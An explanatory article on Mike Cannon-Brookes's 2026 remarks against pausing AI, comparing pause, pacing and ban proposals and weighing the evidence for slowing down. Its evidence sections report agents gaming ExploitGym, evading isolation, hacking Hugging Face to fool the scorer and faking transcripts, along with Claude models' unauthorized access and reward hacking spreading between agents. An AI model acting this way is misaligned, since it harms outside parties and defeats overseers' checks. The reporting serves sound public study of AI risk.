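# Mike Cannon-Brookes on pausing AI: the October 2026 remarks and the case for and against them

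## What did Mike Cannon-Brookes say about pausing AI?

Mike Cannon-Brookes is the co-founder and chief executive of Atlassian, an Australian company whose software helps teams plan and record their work. In the week of 6 October 2026, at the company's Team '26 Europe conference in Amsterdam, he told journalists that Atlassian would not slow its work on artificial intelligence and could not control the wider course of the technology. He also thinks that AI development probably needs no pause, according to *‘It's out of our hands anyway’* (Moore, 2026), a report for the technology site TechRadar.

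A few weeks earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest AI developers, had pledged to slow down. Hornstein reported on this policy, called "pacing", in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*. Cannon-Brookes was therefore rejecting, at least for his own firm, the caution that companies much closer to the technology had just urged. His published remarks are very short, and their meaning depends heavily on who he meant by "we".

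### Atlassian and the AI it sells

Cannon-Brookes started Atlassian in 2002 with Scott Farquhar, a university classmate. He said in Stratechery's *An Interview with Atlassian CEO Mike Cannon-Brookes About Atlassian and AI* that their main aim was to avoid getting real jobs. They first answered other companies' software questions at $350 a time, but decided after about six months that this was a terrible business. They then turned to selling Jira, a tool they had written to keep track of their own problems. Jira started as a bug tracker, which developers use to log faults and follow them until they are fixed. Early versions cost a one-time fee of $800 for any number of users. Cannon-Brookes told Stratechery that tens of millions of people now use Jira every day, and that most of them have nothing to do with technology. Atlassian followed it in 2004 with Confluence, where teams write and keep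 shared documents.

The founders ran Atlassian together until 31 August 2024, the date its *Shareholder letter Q3FY24* gave for Farquhar's last day as co-chief executive. Revenue passed $5.2 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Atlassian's *From the CEO*. In August 2026, *Atlassian defies the 'SaaSpocalypse' with a 39% surge* (Dina, 2026) reported a 28% rise in quarterly revenue.

Atlassian launched its AI assistant, Rovo, in 2024. Rovo has since become an AI agent, a system that uses other software to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. *Atlassian lays groundwork for humans and AI agents to work* (Dotson, 2026) describes a product manager who asked Rovo for a short Instagram video. Rovo looked up how to make one, worked out what the format required and obtained the video tools it lacked. It can work like this for hours, though the user sets the objective, corrects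 the plan and reviews the result.

An assistant of this sort runs on a model, a program that acquires its abilities by training on large amounts of data. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models, and the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. Atlassian is an application company, meaning it builds products on models trained mostly by other firms. In *Atlassian does not use Chinese AI models in production, its CEO says*, Stanciuc (2026) reported from a podcast interview in Amsterdam that the company relies on models from Nvidia and Mistral, among others. Atlassian also adjusts some open-weight models for its own purposes, which is possible because anyone can download and run their parameters, the numbers set during training.

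Casanova and other analysts at the research firm Forrester draw the same line between software platforms and "frontier model providers" in *Atlassian Team 26 the new logic of work*. They think a rich frontier developer is more likely to buy a platform for its data than customers are to write a replacement with AI. The distinction matters for a pause because Atlassian, unlike a frontier developer, has no frontier training run to postpone.

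### The reported words

The story relies on four quotations from Mike Cannon-Brookes, totalling 23 words. TechRadar put "It's out of our hands anyway" in its headline on 10 October and "There's nothing that we can do" in the line beneath. *Atlassian's CEO says AI can't be paused* (2026), published the same day by the Pakistani newspaper The News International, included two more: "Will we slow down? No, we won't" and "We cannot control that".

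According to TechRadar's headline, Cannon-Brookes said there "probably isn't a need to pause AI development", but those words come after the headline's closing quotation mark, so they are TechRadar's summary of his view. The summary may be fair, but readers can't tell from the headline whether "probably" is his word or an editor's, and the word makes a real difference to how confident he sounds.

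The two headlines also differ on what his opinion is. According to TechRadar's, AI development doesn't need to pause; according to The News International's, it can't. Many people hold one of these views without the other. Someone campaigning for a pause may privately doubt that it will ever happen, and someone optimistic about AI safety may think governments could stop AI development next month if they wanted to.

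The two articles may also not be independent sources. Moore was following the conference and on 7 October had published another piece on the chief executive's message there, *'Working with AI isn't single player any more — it's multiplayer'* (Moore, 2026). The News International attributes its quotations only to remarks made to "media" at the event, and it published its article a little under an hour after TechRadar's. It may have had a reporter in the room or worked from TechRadar's story. Its report is still useful because it paraphrases some of Cannon-Brookes's reasoning. He reportedly argued that countries are competing to lead in AI, so development will continue whatever one firm does, and Atlassian has to deal with the world as it is.

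### Pause, pacing and ban

Both headlines use the word "pause", but the quoted question is about whether "we" will "slow down". Pausing and slowing down are different proposals in the argument over AI, and people often confuse them with a third, a ban.

A pause is a temporary stop to the training of more capable models. Existing models stay in use, and an application company could keep building products with them during the pause. Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping training, so that safety work can keep up. For instance, a developer might wait longer between generations of models. A ban is a legal prohibition on building AI above some level of capability, and it need not have an end date. Companies could in principle agree among themselves to a pause or to pacing, but a state has to pass and enforce a ban.

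Much of the safety work in question concerns misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. For example, a programming agent told to make a failing test pass might delete the test. That is a nuisance in an office, but the people who want to slow AI development worry about the same fault in systems far more capable than today's, where people might not notice it in time or be able to undo the damage.

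Anthropic and OpenAI had pledged to slow the pace of development, which is pacing rather than a pause. So even if TechRadar's paraphrase is exact and Cannon-Brookes does think a pause is unnecessary, that opinion doesn't rebut their proposal, because someone can oppose stopping training and still want it to go more slowly. "Will we slow down? No, we won't" comes closer to a reply because it addresses slowing down. But it is about what "we" will do, and Atlassian was not one of the companies that would be doing the pacing.

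### Four claims

The reports attribute four separate claims to him:

1. AI development probably does not need a pause.
2. Rivalry between countries will keep development going.
3. Atlassian cannot control that.
4. Atlassian will not slow its own work.

The claim that a pause is unnecessary is a judgment about risk, and it is the least supported of the four because it rests on the wording of one headline. The News International's account contains nothing to support it, and reports no view from him on how likely misalignment is, how good the present safeguards are, or what would change his mind. The claim about rivalry is a forecast, and is also paraphrased. His statement that Atlassian cannot control the race is a claim about power. It is quoted directly, though the newspaper supplied the context for what "that" refers to. The refusal to slow down is a decision, and he is in a good position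 to carry it out because he runs the company.

Together, the rivalry, the lack of control and the refusal form a familiar argument. If other countries will continue whatever Atlassian does, and Atlassian cannot change their minds, then slowing down would make it lose ground to competitors without making anyone safer. This is a reasonable argument about what one software company should do, provided the forecast about other countries is right.

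The remark "It's out of our hands anyway" has no bearing on whether a pause is needed, because being unable to control a danger doesn't show how serious it is. People say "anyway" to set aside a question whose answer would not change what they do. Somebody who was sure that a pause was urgent could have said the same thing.

### Who is "we"?

All four quotations contain "we" or "our", and the strength of what Cannon-Brookes said varies enormously with who belongs to that group.

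If Cannon-Brookes meant Atlassian when he said "It's out of our hands", his claim is modest and hard to dispute, because a company that trains no frontier models cannot stop others from training them. But then the remark is not an argument against a slowdown, which would be up to frontier developers and governments rather than Atlassian.

He might have been speaking for the software industry, or for application companies in general, which would make "There's nothing that we can do" a bolder claim. Firms that build on other people's models include customers of the frontier developers, and together those customers could withhold at least some money and set some conditions. The claim would then need a further argument that such pressure would fail, and neither the headline nor the quotation includes one.

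Cannon-Brookes may instead have used "we" to mean everyone. On this reading, no company, government or agreement between governments could slow AI down, and "Will we slow down? No, we won't" is a prediction about the human race rather than a business decision. The prediction then depends entirely on the rivalry between countries, which would have to be strong enough to defeat any treaty or law, as well as restraint by the frontier developers, who decide when their own training runs begin.

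The News International's headline says that AI can't be paused, which suggests the widest reading, that "we" means everybody. The article's text mostly suggests the narrowest, that "we" means Atlassian. The line under the headline says that Atlassian won't change its "development lifecycle", and the paragraph on rivalry is about what happens regardless of a single firm's choices. The narrow reading is surely the most likely for "Will we slow down?", since a chief executive talking to the press at his own company's conference usually means the company when he says "we". "There's nothing that we can do" is harder to interpret. He may well have moved from one sense to another in the same answer, and readers risk accepting the much larger claim about everybody because the claim about Atlassian is plainly true.

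### The concession and the benefits

In The News International's paraphrase, Cannon-Brookes conceded that he may be too pragmatic, then repeated that the matter is not in his control. His concession fairly describes the weakness in his position. He takes the situation as given and asks what to do within it, which is more or less what shareholders pay a chief executive to do. But other people taking the same pragmatic approach are part of that situation.

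He pointed instead to the rewards of AI, chiefly gains in efficiency and productivity. Atlassian is betting on those gains. In March it laid off roughly 1,600 people, a tenth of its staff, saying that this would pay for investment in AI and in sales to large companies. The gains would be a strong objection to a proposal to stop using AI, but they are a weaker objection to a pause, because today's models would keep running. Customers would lose the extra benefit that models not yet trained would have brought during the pause.

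It is uncertain how much that would be, but Cannon-Brookes has given a reason to think it is less than it sounds. In *'The accountability is with Mike'* (Ang, 2026), a *Fortune* interview at the Singapore Grand Prix, he said that AI can already do "amazing, crazily super-powerful things" but that most people do very basic things with it because the interfaces are poor. If he is right, existing models could provide a large part of the productivity he has in mind, and Atlassian could spend a pause improving the interfaces. However, The News International quotes him as saying that customers pay for "the software we will build". A company that sells on the promise of improvement would benefit from better models, and may be unable to deliver some of what it promises without them.

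He does discuss the dangers of using AI agents at work. He told Ang that an employee who uses an agent is responsible for what it does, and that a document's history should show an agent's changes just as it would a colleague's. He also worried about agents leaking internal documents to people without permission to see them. These are sensible workplace precautions, and a good record of who set which agent to work would help a company trace the damage from a misaligned one. But they apply once a model is in use, and don't help with the earlier decision that the calls for a slowdown are about, which is whether to train the next, more capable model yet.

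## Which calls for a slowdown was he answering?

Mike Cannon-Brookes does not say in any of the four quotations which proposal he was rejecting, and there were several by October 2026. People outside the industry had been asking AI developers to stop or slow down since 2023. Over the summer of 2026, the developers' own employees joined them, then a United States senator, and finally the chief executives. Their proposals were different enough that a person could reject some and agree with the rest.

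### The six-month pause of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter to all AI developers. The letter asked them to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, immediately and for at least six months. It said governments should force them to stop if they refused. The signatories, who included Elon Musk, wanted nobody to develop powerful systems without first being confident that the effects "will be positive and their risks will be manageable", according to the copy of the letter on Longterm Wiki.

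This was a pause in the strict sense, with a capability threshold and a minimum length. No leading developer announced one in response, and that July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. In October 2025 the institute organised another statement, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence, instead of a pause of at least six months. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and strong public support for doing so.

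Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks the 2023 idea made little sense at the time because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking, so safety researchers had little to study. Amodei compares studying those models to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can observe and try to correct, and he believes that even an extra year or two of that work could greatly reduce the risk.

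That is a good argument about laboratory research, but it doesn't cover everything the letter's signatories asked for. They also wanted developers to spend the six months agreeing on shared safety protocols, with independent experts checking that they followed them. That work could have started without a deceptive model to study. Three and a half years later, Amodei made outside inspection the first step of his own plan.

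Amodei, the best-known advocate of pacing, once objected to a pause for reasons very similar to those Cannon-Brookes gave in Amsterdam. In an earlier interview he said that stopping the technology was "just not possible", because geopolitical adversaries would carry on and trillions of dollars of capital stood in the way. He later came to think that rivalry limits how far developers can slow down but does not rule out a slowdown.

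### The employees' letter

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It disclosed at the same time that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. Anthropic was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which developers use AI to build more capable AI, which then speeds up the next round. The mechanism would make a pause possible, but creating it would not itself slow development.

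On 28 July, employees of several frontier developers made a similar request in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", but called it "pacing" instead. The letter had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A day later, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, gave the number as 1,224 and reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. By one rough count based on LinkedIn staff numbers, almost a tenth of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind.

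The letter's signatories ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that would let the world deliberately pace automated AI development. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed but said he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, only that there should be a plan for one. His colleague Micah Carroll, who also signed, thought the world might urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban, in the near future.

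Mowshowitz thinks the drafters were skilful in leaving room for both men. People could sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or whether the time to act had come, and the word "pacing" separated the request from older demands for a pause or shutdown. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, considered this vagueness a fault. He complained that the public would take "emerging risks" to mean models that sometimes escape and hack other companies, while signatories could privately mean machines that replace us.

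Cannon-Brookes could agree with this letter without retracting any of his reported remarks. The signatories accept his premise, writing that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the technology. He concluded that nothing could be done about this, at least by his company, while they concluded that governments should start building a way for everyone to slow down together. He and the signatories disagree about whether the rivalry is unavoidable or a problem that people could solve with enough preparation, and his published remarks assert his view without arguing for it.

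### A pause and a ban in Congress

On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill that would go much further than the employees had, combining a temporary pause with a permanent ban. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), and OpenAI released its new model, Astra, the same day.

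The pause would stop advanced AI development until a new federal agency was running and had established safety rules and a process for reviewing models, which might take months or many years. The ban would prohibit developing or deploying superintelligence, and the United States would seek agreements to extend it to the rest of the world. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, companies that broke or evaded the pause or the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

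The ban's scope depends on the definition of superintelligence. The announcement uses the term for systems that "surpass human intelligence", or that could overthrow governments or resist being shut down. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a lower bar. It includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. Today's models already match skilled people at programming, mathematics and many other tasks, so under the summary's wording a court might have to decide whether the ban covered products already on sale.

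The sponsors defend the pause partly by quoting the developers' own earlier promises to pause under certain conditions. OpenAI had said that it would "halt further development" if its technology outgrew its ability to operate safely, and Anthropic promised in 2023 to "pause the scaling" of its models if they outran its safeguards. Sanders and Casar say that neither company took meaningful steps to keep these promises.

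On 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws sent the frontier developers a letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They asked the companies to work together on pacing AI development until research on preventing misalignment, and safety work generally, had made progress. They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. Unlike Sanders, who proposed to compel the companies, the lawmakers were asking them to cooperate.

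### "Gambling with our lives"

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast quantities of data. He started at OpenAI, then moved to Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. "Neither company is acting responsibly", he wrote in a post on X quoted in The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. He said they were racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

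The common suspicion that AI companies talk about doom to make their products sound powerful doesn't fit Coxon well. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his equity vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026), so he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. Giving up the money is good evidence that he meant what he said, though not that he was right.

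The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reported his complaint that his former colleagues' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it operates under. He did not dismiss that work as fake. He left the industry altogether and called on other staff to rethink their work, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported. He was asking individual researchers, and he set no threshold or time limit that a company could accept or refuse. But his post had more than 115 million views within about a day, and it made the pace of AI development a topic for people who had never heard of pretraining.

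### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Saturday, 12 September. He wrote that he had changed his mind because AI was advancing drastically faster as it increasingly helped to build the next generation of AI, and because OpenAI had revealed in July that its agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code.

Amodei's plan is for pacing, which means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he expects progress to continue to seem fast.

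The first step is to embed evaluators, outside inspectors with employee-like access, in each frontier developer. Amodei gives METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as an example. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and on its own, and Amodei called on governments to require it of other frontier developers.

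Inspection alone doesn't slow development, since a company could let METR's evaluators in and still train its next model as fast as it had planned. Amodei argues for inspection because nobody could otherwise verify a promise to slow down. He described a more direct effect in a television interview the next day, according to a Chinese report by 龙, *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*. He said evaluators could tell a company how fast they were able to keep up, which might help set an upper limit on the pace. Someone would still need to enforce that limit. Amodei compares his evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that those supervisors are there because the government requires it.

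The second step is the one that would slow the growth of capabilities. Frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei says that some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support, because rivals who agree to hold back their products may break competition law. Whether they deserve an exemption is disputed. The subheading of *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for one "a ruse".

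Amodei also limits how far the second step can go. He thinks democracies cannot safely slow down by more than the time by which American companies are ahead of their Chinese rivals in capability. If they did, Chinese projects would overtake them. The third step is meant to loosen this limit. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, while recognizing that compliance would be hard to verify. He does not insist that the steps happen in order and expects some to be much harder than others.

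Anthropic took on only one of the three steps by itself, and that step involves no slowing. The other two depend on competitors and governments. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that after the essay, Anthropic's public policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for a national law requiring tests of frontier models, with the power to block unsafe ones. Amodei published his own principles for legislation in a second essay in November, too late for Cannon-Brookes to have been answering them.

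In the same television interview, Amodei rejected the Sanders ban because it would mean never getting the medical breakthroughs he hopes AI will bring. Apparently, neither he nor Cannon-Brookes thinks everyone should stop training more capable models.

### The rivals reply

Musk answered within about an hour. His full reply was "Dario is right", according to the timeline in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Berkowitz writes that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. That is true of the July letter, but Musk had signed the one in 2023.

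At 12:30 p.m., Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". He called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and added that "we will do the same". *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) printed his post in full. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" and that he thought "the direction is correct", although "the details need working through".

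Remarkably, the heads of four fierce competitors agreed in a single day that the industry should slow down, though not on by how much. Only Altman's reply contained a new commitment, which was to the evaluators. Musk and Hassabis supported slowing down without saying what their own companies would do. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, promptly dared OpenAI and Anthropic to start pacing themselves without waiting for the government.

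### What a rejected pause leaves unanswered

In the ten weeks before Cannon-Brookes spoke, only Sanders and Casar asked for a law to pause or ban anything. The employees, the state lawmakers and Amodei all asked for AI development to be paced, or for the means to pace it. If Cannon-Brookes thinks that AI development probably doesn't need a pause, he disagrees with the Senate bill and the 2023 letter, but not necessarily with Amodei. Amodei's essay was by far the most prominent of the recent calls and the most likely reason for journalists to raise the subject.

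Pausing and pacing can overlap. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified level of capability are developed in a given jurisdiction. Suppose a government barred anyone from training a model above some level before next June. A developer that was ready in January would have to wait five months, which would feel much like a pause. Someone who thought no such wait could ever be justified would have to reject this kind of pacing too. "Probably isn't a need" is a milder view, and it leaves room for developers to take longer over safety tests.

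Of these calls, only the Sanders ban might bind Atlassian directly. It covers deployment as well as development, so the company could not build a banned model into Rovo.

| Proposal | Who would slow | What would slow | For how long | On what condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, March 2023 (pause) | All AI developers | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | None; governments should step in if developers refuse |
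| Employees' letter, July 2026 (tools for pacing) | Nobody yet | Automated AI development, if it becomes necessary | Left open | Governments and others first develop the tools |
| Sanders and Casar, September 2026 (pause) | Developers of advanced AI in the United States | Advanced AI development | Until a new federal agency has rules and a review process | Congress passes the bill |
| Sanders and Casar, September 2026 (ban) | Everyone in the United States, and other countries by agreement | Development and deployment of superintelligence | Permanently | Congress passes the bill; other countries agree |
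| State lawmakers, September 2026 (pacing) | Frontier developers, acting together | Frontier AI development | Until alignment and safety work progresses | Developers cooperate |
| Amodei's first step (checks for pacing) | Nobody directly | Nothing directly | Evaluators stay indefinitely | None for Anthropic; he wants governments to require it of others |
| Amodei's second step (pacing) | Frontier developers in democracies | Growth in capabilities | No longer than their lead over China allows | Developers agree, with government support |
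| Amodei's third step (pacing) | Developers in democratic and authoritarian countries | Growth in capabilities | Left open | Governments agree and can verify compliance |

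## Does the evidence show a need to slow down?

According to Moore's headline, Mike Cannon-Brookes thinks there probably isn't a need to pause AI development. A slowdown would be necessary only if development at its present speed carried a serious chance of grave harm, delay would reduce that chance, and no milder measure would reduce it as much.

Someone can think that an AI catastrophe probably won't happen and still think that the world needs to slow down to avoid one, just as every house needs a smoke alarm even though most never burn down.

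Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is *p* at full speed and *q* after a slowdown, the catastrophe would do harm *H*, and slowing down would do harm *C*. Slowing down is worth it if (*p* − *q*) × *H* is greater than *C*. If it cut the chance from 3% to 2%, it would be worth it if the catastrophe was more than a hundred times as harmful as the delay. If a less harmful measure, doing harm *c*, would cut the chance to *r*, the slowdown is the better choice only if (*r* − *q*) × *H* is greater than *C* − *c*. Nobody knows these numbers with any precision. But *C* is larger for a pause than for pacing, so the same evidence could justify pacing but not a pause.

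### The attack on Hugging Face

The incident that helped change Dario Amodei's mind began in July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents in ExploitGym, a test of how well agents can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but roughly 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The three spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had written and done.

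The agents had the rather petty motive of cheating on the benchmark. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the permitted way, and agents given impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. Within hours they could produce the right answer to any task. But they wrongly expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they broke into Hugging Face's servers, mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked and how to fool it.

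The agents had clear instructions about which method was permitted, and agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained faked records of an agent's actions, although the fakes investigators found were small, obvious tests. When agents wrote about tampering with transcripts, they wrote about deceiving the scorer, not people.

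Amodei wrote that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. Wijk and colleagues did not check how serious the break-in was, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded that question. The agreement also excluded the most important question here, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

Anthropic has had similar accidents. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. This makes Claude's actions more excusable than those of OpenAI's agents. In a separate test, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access.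 The model went beyond the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe as the first four, so serious incidents of this kind are apparently rare. That is less reassuring if a single incident could do a lot of damage.

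### Amodei's forecast

In his September essay, Amodei imagined a swarm as misaligned as the Hugging Face attackers but more capable. He worried that in 6 to 12 months it could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers under common control) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

That period runs from March to September 2027, so nobody can yet say whether he was right. He gave no probability, and he forecast what a swarm could do, which is easier to defend than a forecast that one will do it.

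The forecast assumes that hacking ability will keep growing quickly, and so far it has. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) introduced Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI's testers reviewed the network's design for security and did not deliberately leave a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help, and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, as Thesis9 reported in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

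GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Sol was one of the two models behind the July attack, though it accounted for only about 5% of the agents. In the spring, Claude Mythos Preview achieved the best result on an easier AISI network, with 3 successes in 10 attempts.

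The test was easier for the models because AISI switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave them a head start. A member of the public could not simply use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a real company. Even so, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their resilience now, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

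Tests on real software and hardware show a smaller jump. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% for Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any of the most difficult, "Elite" challenges. Taking over the internet would presumably require at least that level of ability.

AISI also estimates the length of the security tasks a model can complete on its own, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February it calculated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months at 80% reliability, down from its previous estimate of 8 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over the 6 to 12 months of Amodei's forecast, tasks would become 2.4 to 5.9 times longer at the faster rate and 1.7 to 2.8 times longer at the slower one. Newer models have done better than the earlier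 projections. But nobody knows how long a human expert would need to "take over the internet", so although the trend makes the forecast possible, we can't conclude from it that the forecast is likely.

### Cheating among agents

Amodei also assumes that later agents will be as misaligned as the ones in July. Astra's results can't be used to test this, because AISI's staff had asked the models to break in. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) comes closer to a test, with a harmless, small-scale version of what happened at OpenAI.

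Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six frontier models, and registered the designs in advance. The agents received programming problems in which one test was faulty. Correct code failed that test, and the only way to pass it was to game it, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of one another's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record cheated anyway. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each saw the code of six neighbours, and 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

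So a model that behaves well alone may behave badly among other agents, and developers who test agents one at a time will miss this. That makes Amodei's assumption more believable, because the July agents also had impossible tasks and worked alongside other agents that had found a way to cheat.

Gaming a programming test is still very different from attacking a company. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and some agents may have copied it because it was the only working code they had seen. All 3,055 agents in the large networks followed the rule when they moved to a second problem.

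One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied a cheat. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so a capable model need not behave this way. This isn't enough to conclude that Anthropic has solved the problem, because good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which an older Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

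### AI that helps to build AI

Amodei's other reason for slowing down is recursive self-improvement, which he believes has been speeding up AI progress since about the summer. If he is right, developers will have less and less time to correct each model before a more capable one replaces it.

Anthropic's disclosure that Claude writes most of its code is weak evidence for this. Besides programming, AI research involves deciding which experiments to run and waiting for enough computing power to run them, so a company could produce several times as much code without its models improving several times as fast.

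METR looked more closely, using private data from Anthropic, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Outsiders can't check most of the key evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative because Anthropic thought it might speed up other developers. That is a sensible reason, but it leaves the public debating recursive self-improvement without the best data. The data may not have settled the debate anyway, since METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at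 both organisations were very uncertain.

A confirmed feedback loop would be a strong reason to slow down. METR's findings are weaker than that, but an early warning threshold is supposed to prompt action before anyone is certain.

### Reasons to think the risk is low

METR's work also gives Cannon-Brookes some support. Ten days after the reports of his remarks, METR published another review of the same risk report, this time on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment.

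Their reason supports his argument less. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training would have prevented harm. They also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions.

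There is also some reassuring evidence about biological weapons, another reason people give for caution. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models did not significantly affect whether they completed a core set of tasks. This trial is more informative than a written exam because laboratory work takes manual skill as well as knowledge.

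However, a trial of 153 people could easily miss a modest effect, and someone with scientific training might gain more from a model's advice than a novice would. The models were also from mid-2025, which makes them very old by this field's standards. Hong and colleagues and METR's reviewers both found that models from a particular date could not yet do much harm. A slowdown would delay later models, and neither finding is much evidence about those.

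### What would the extra time buy?

A danger, however grave, is a reason to wait only if waiting would reduce it. Amodei argues that it would, because researchers can study how current models misbehave and learn to correct it.

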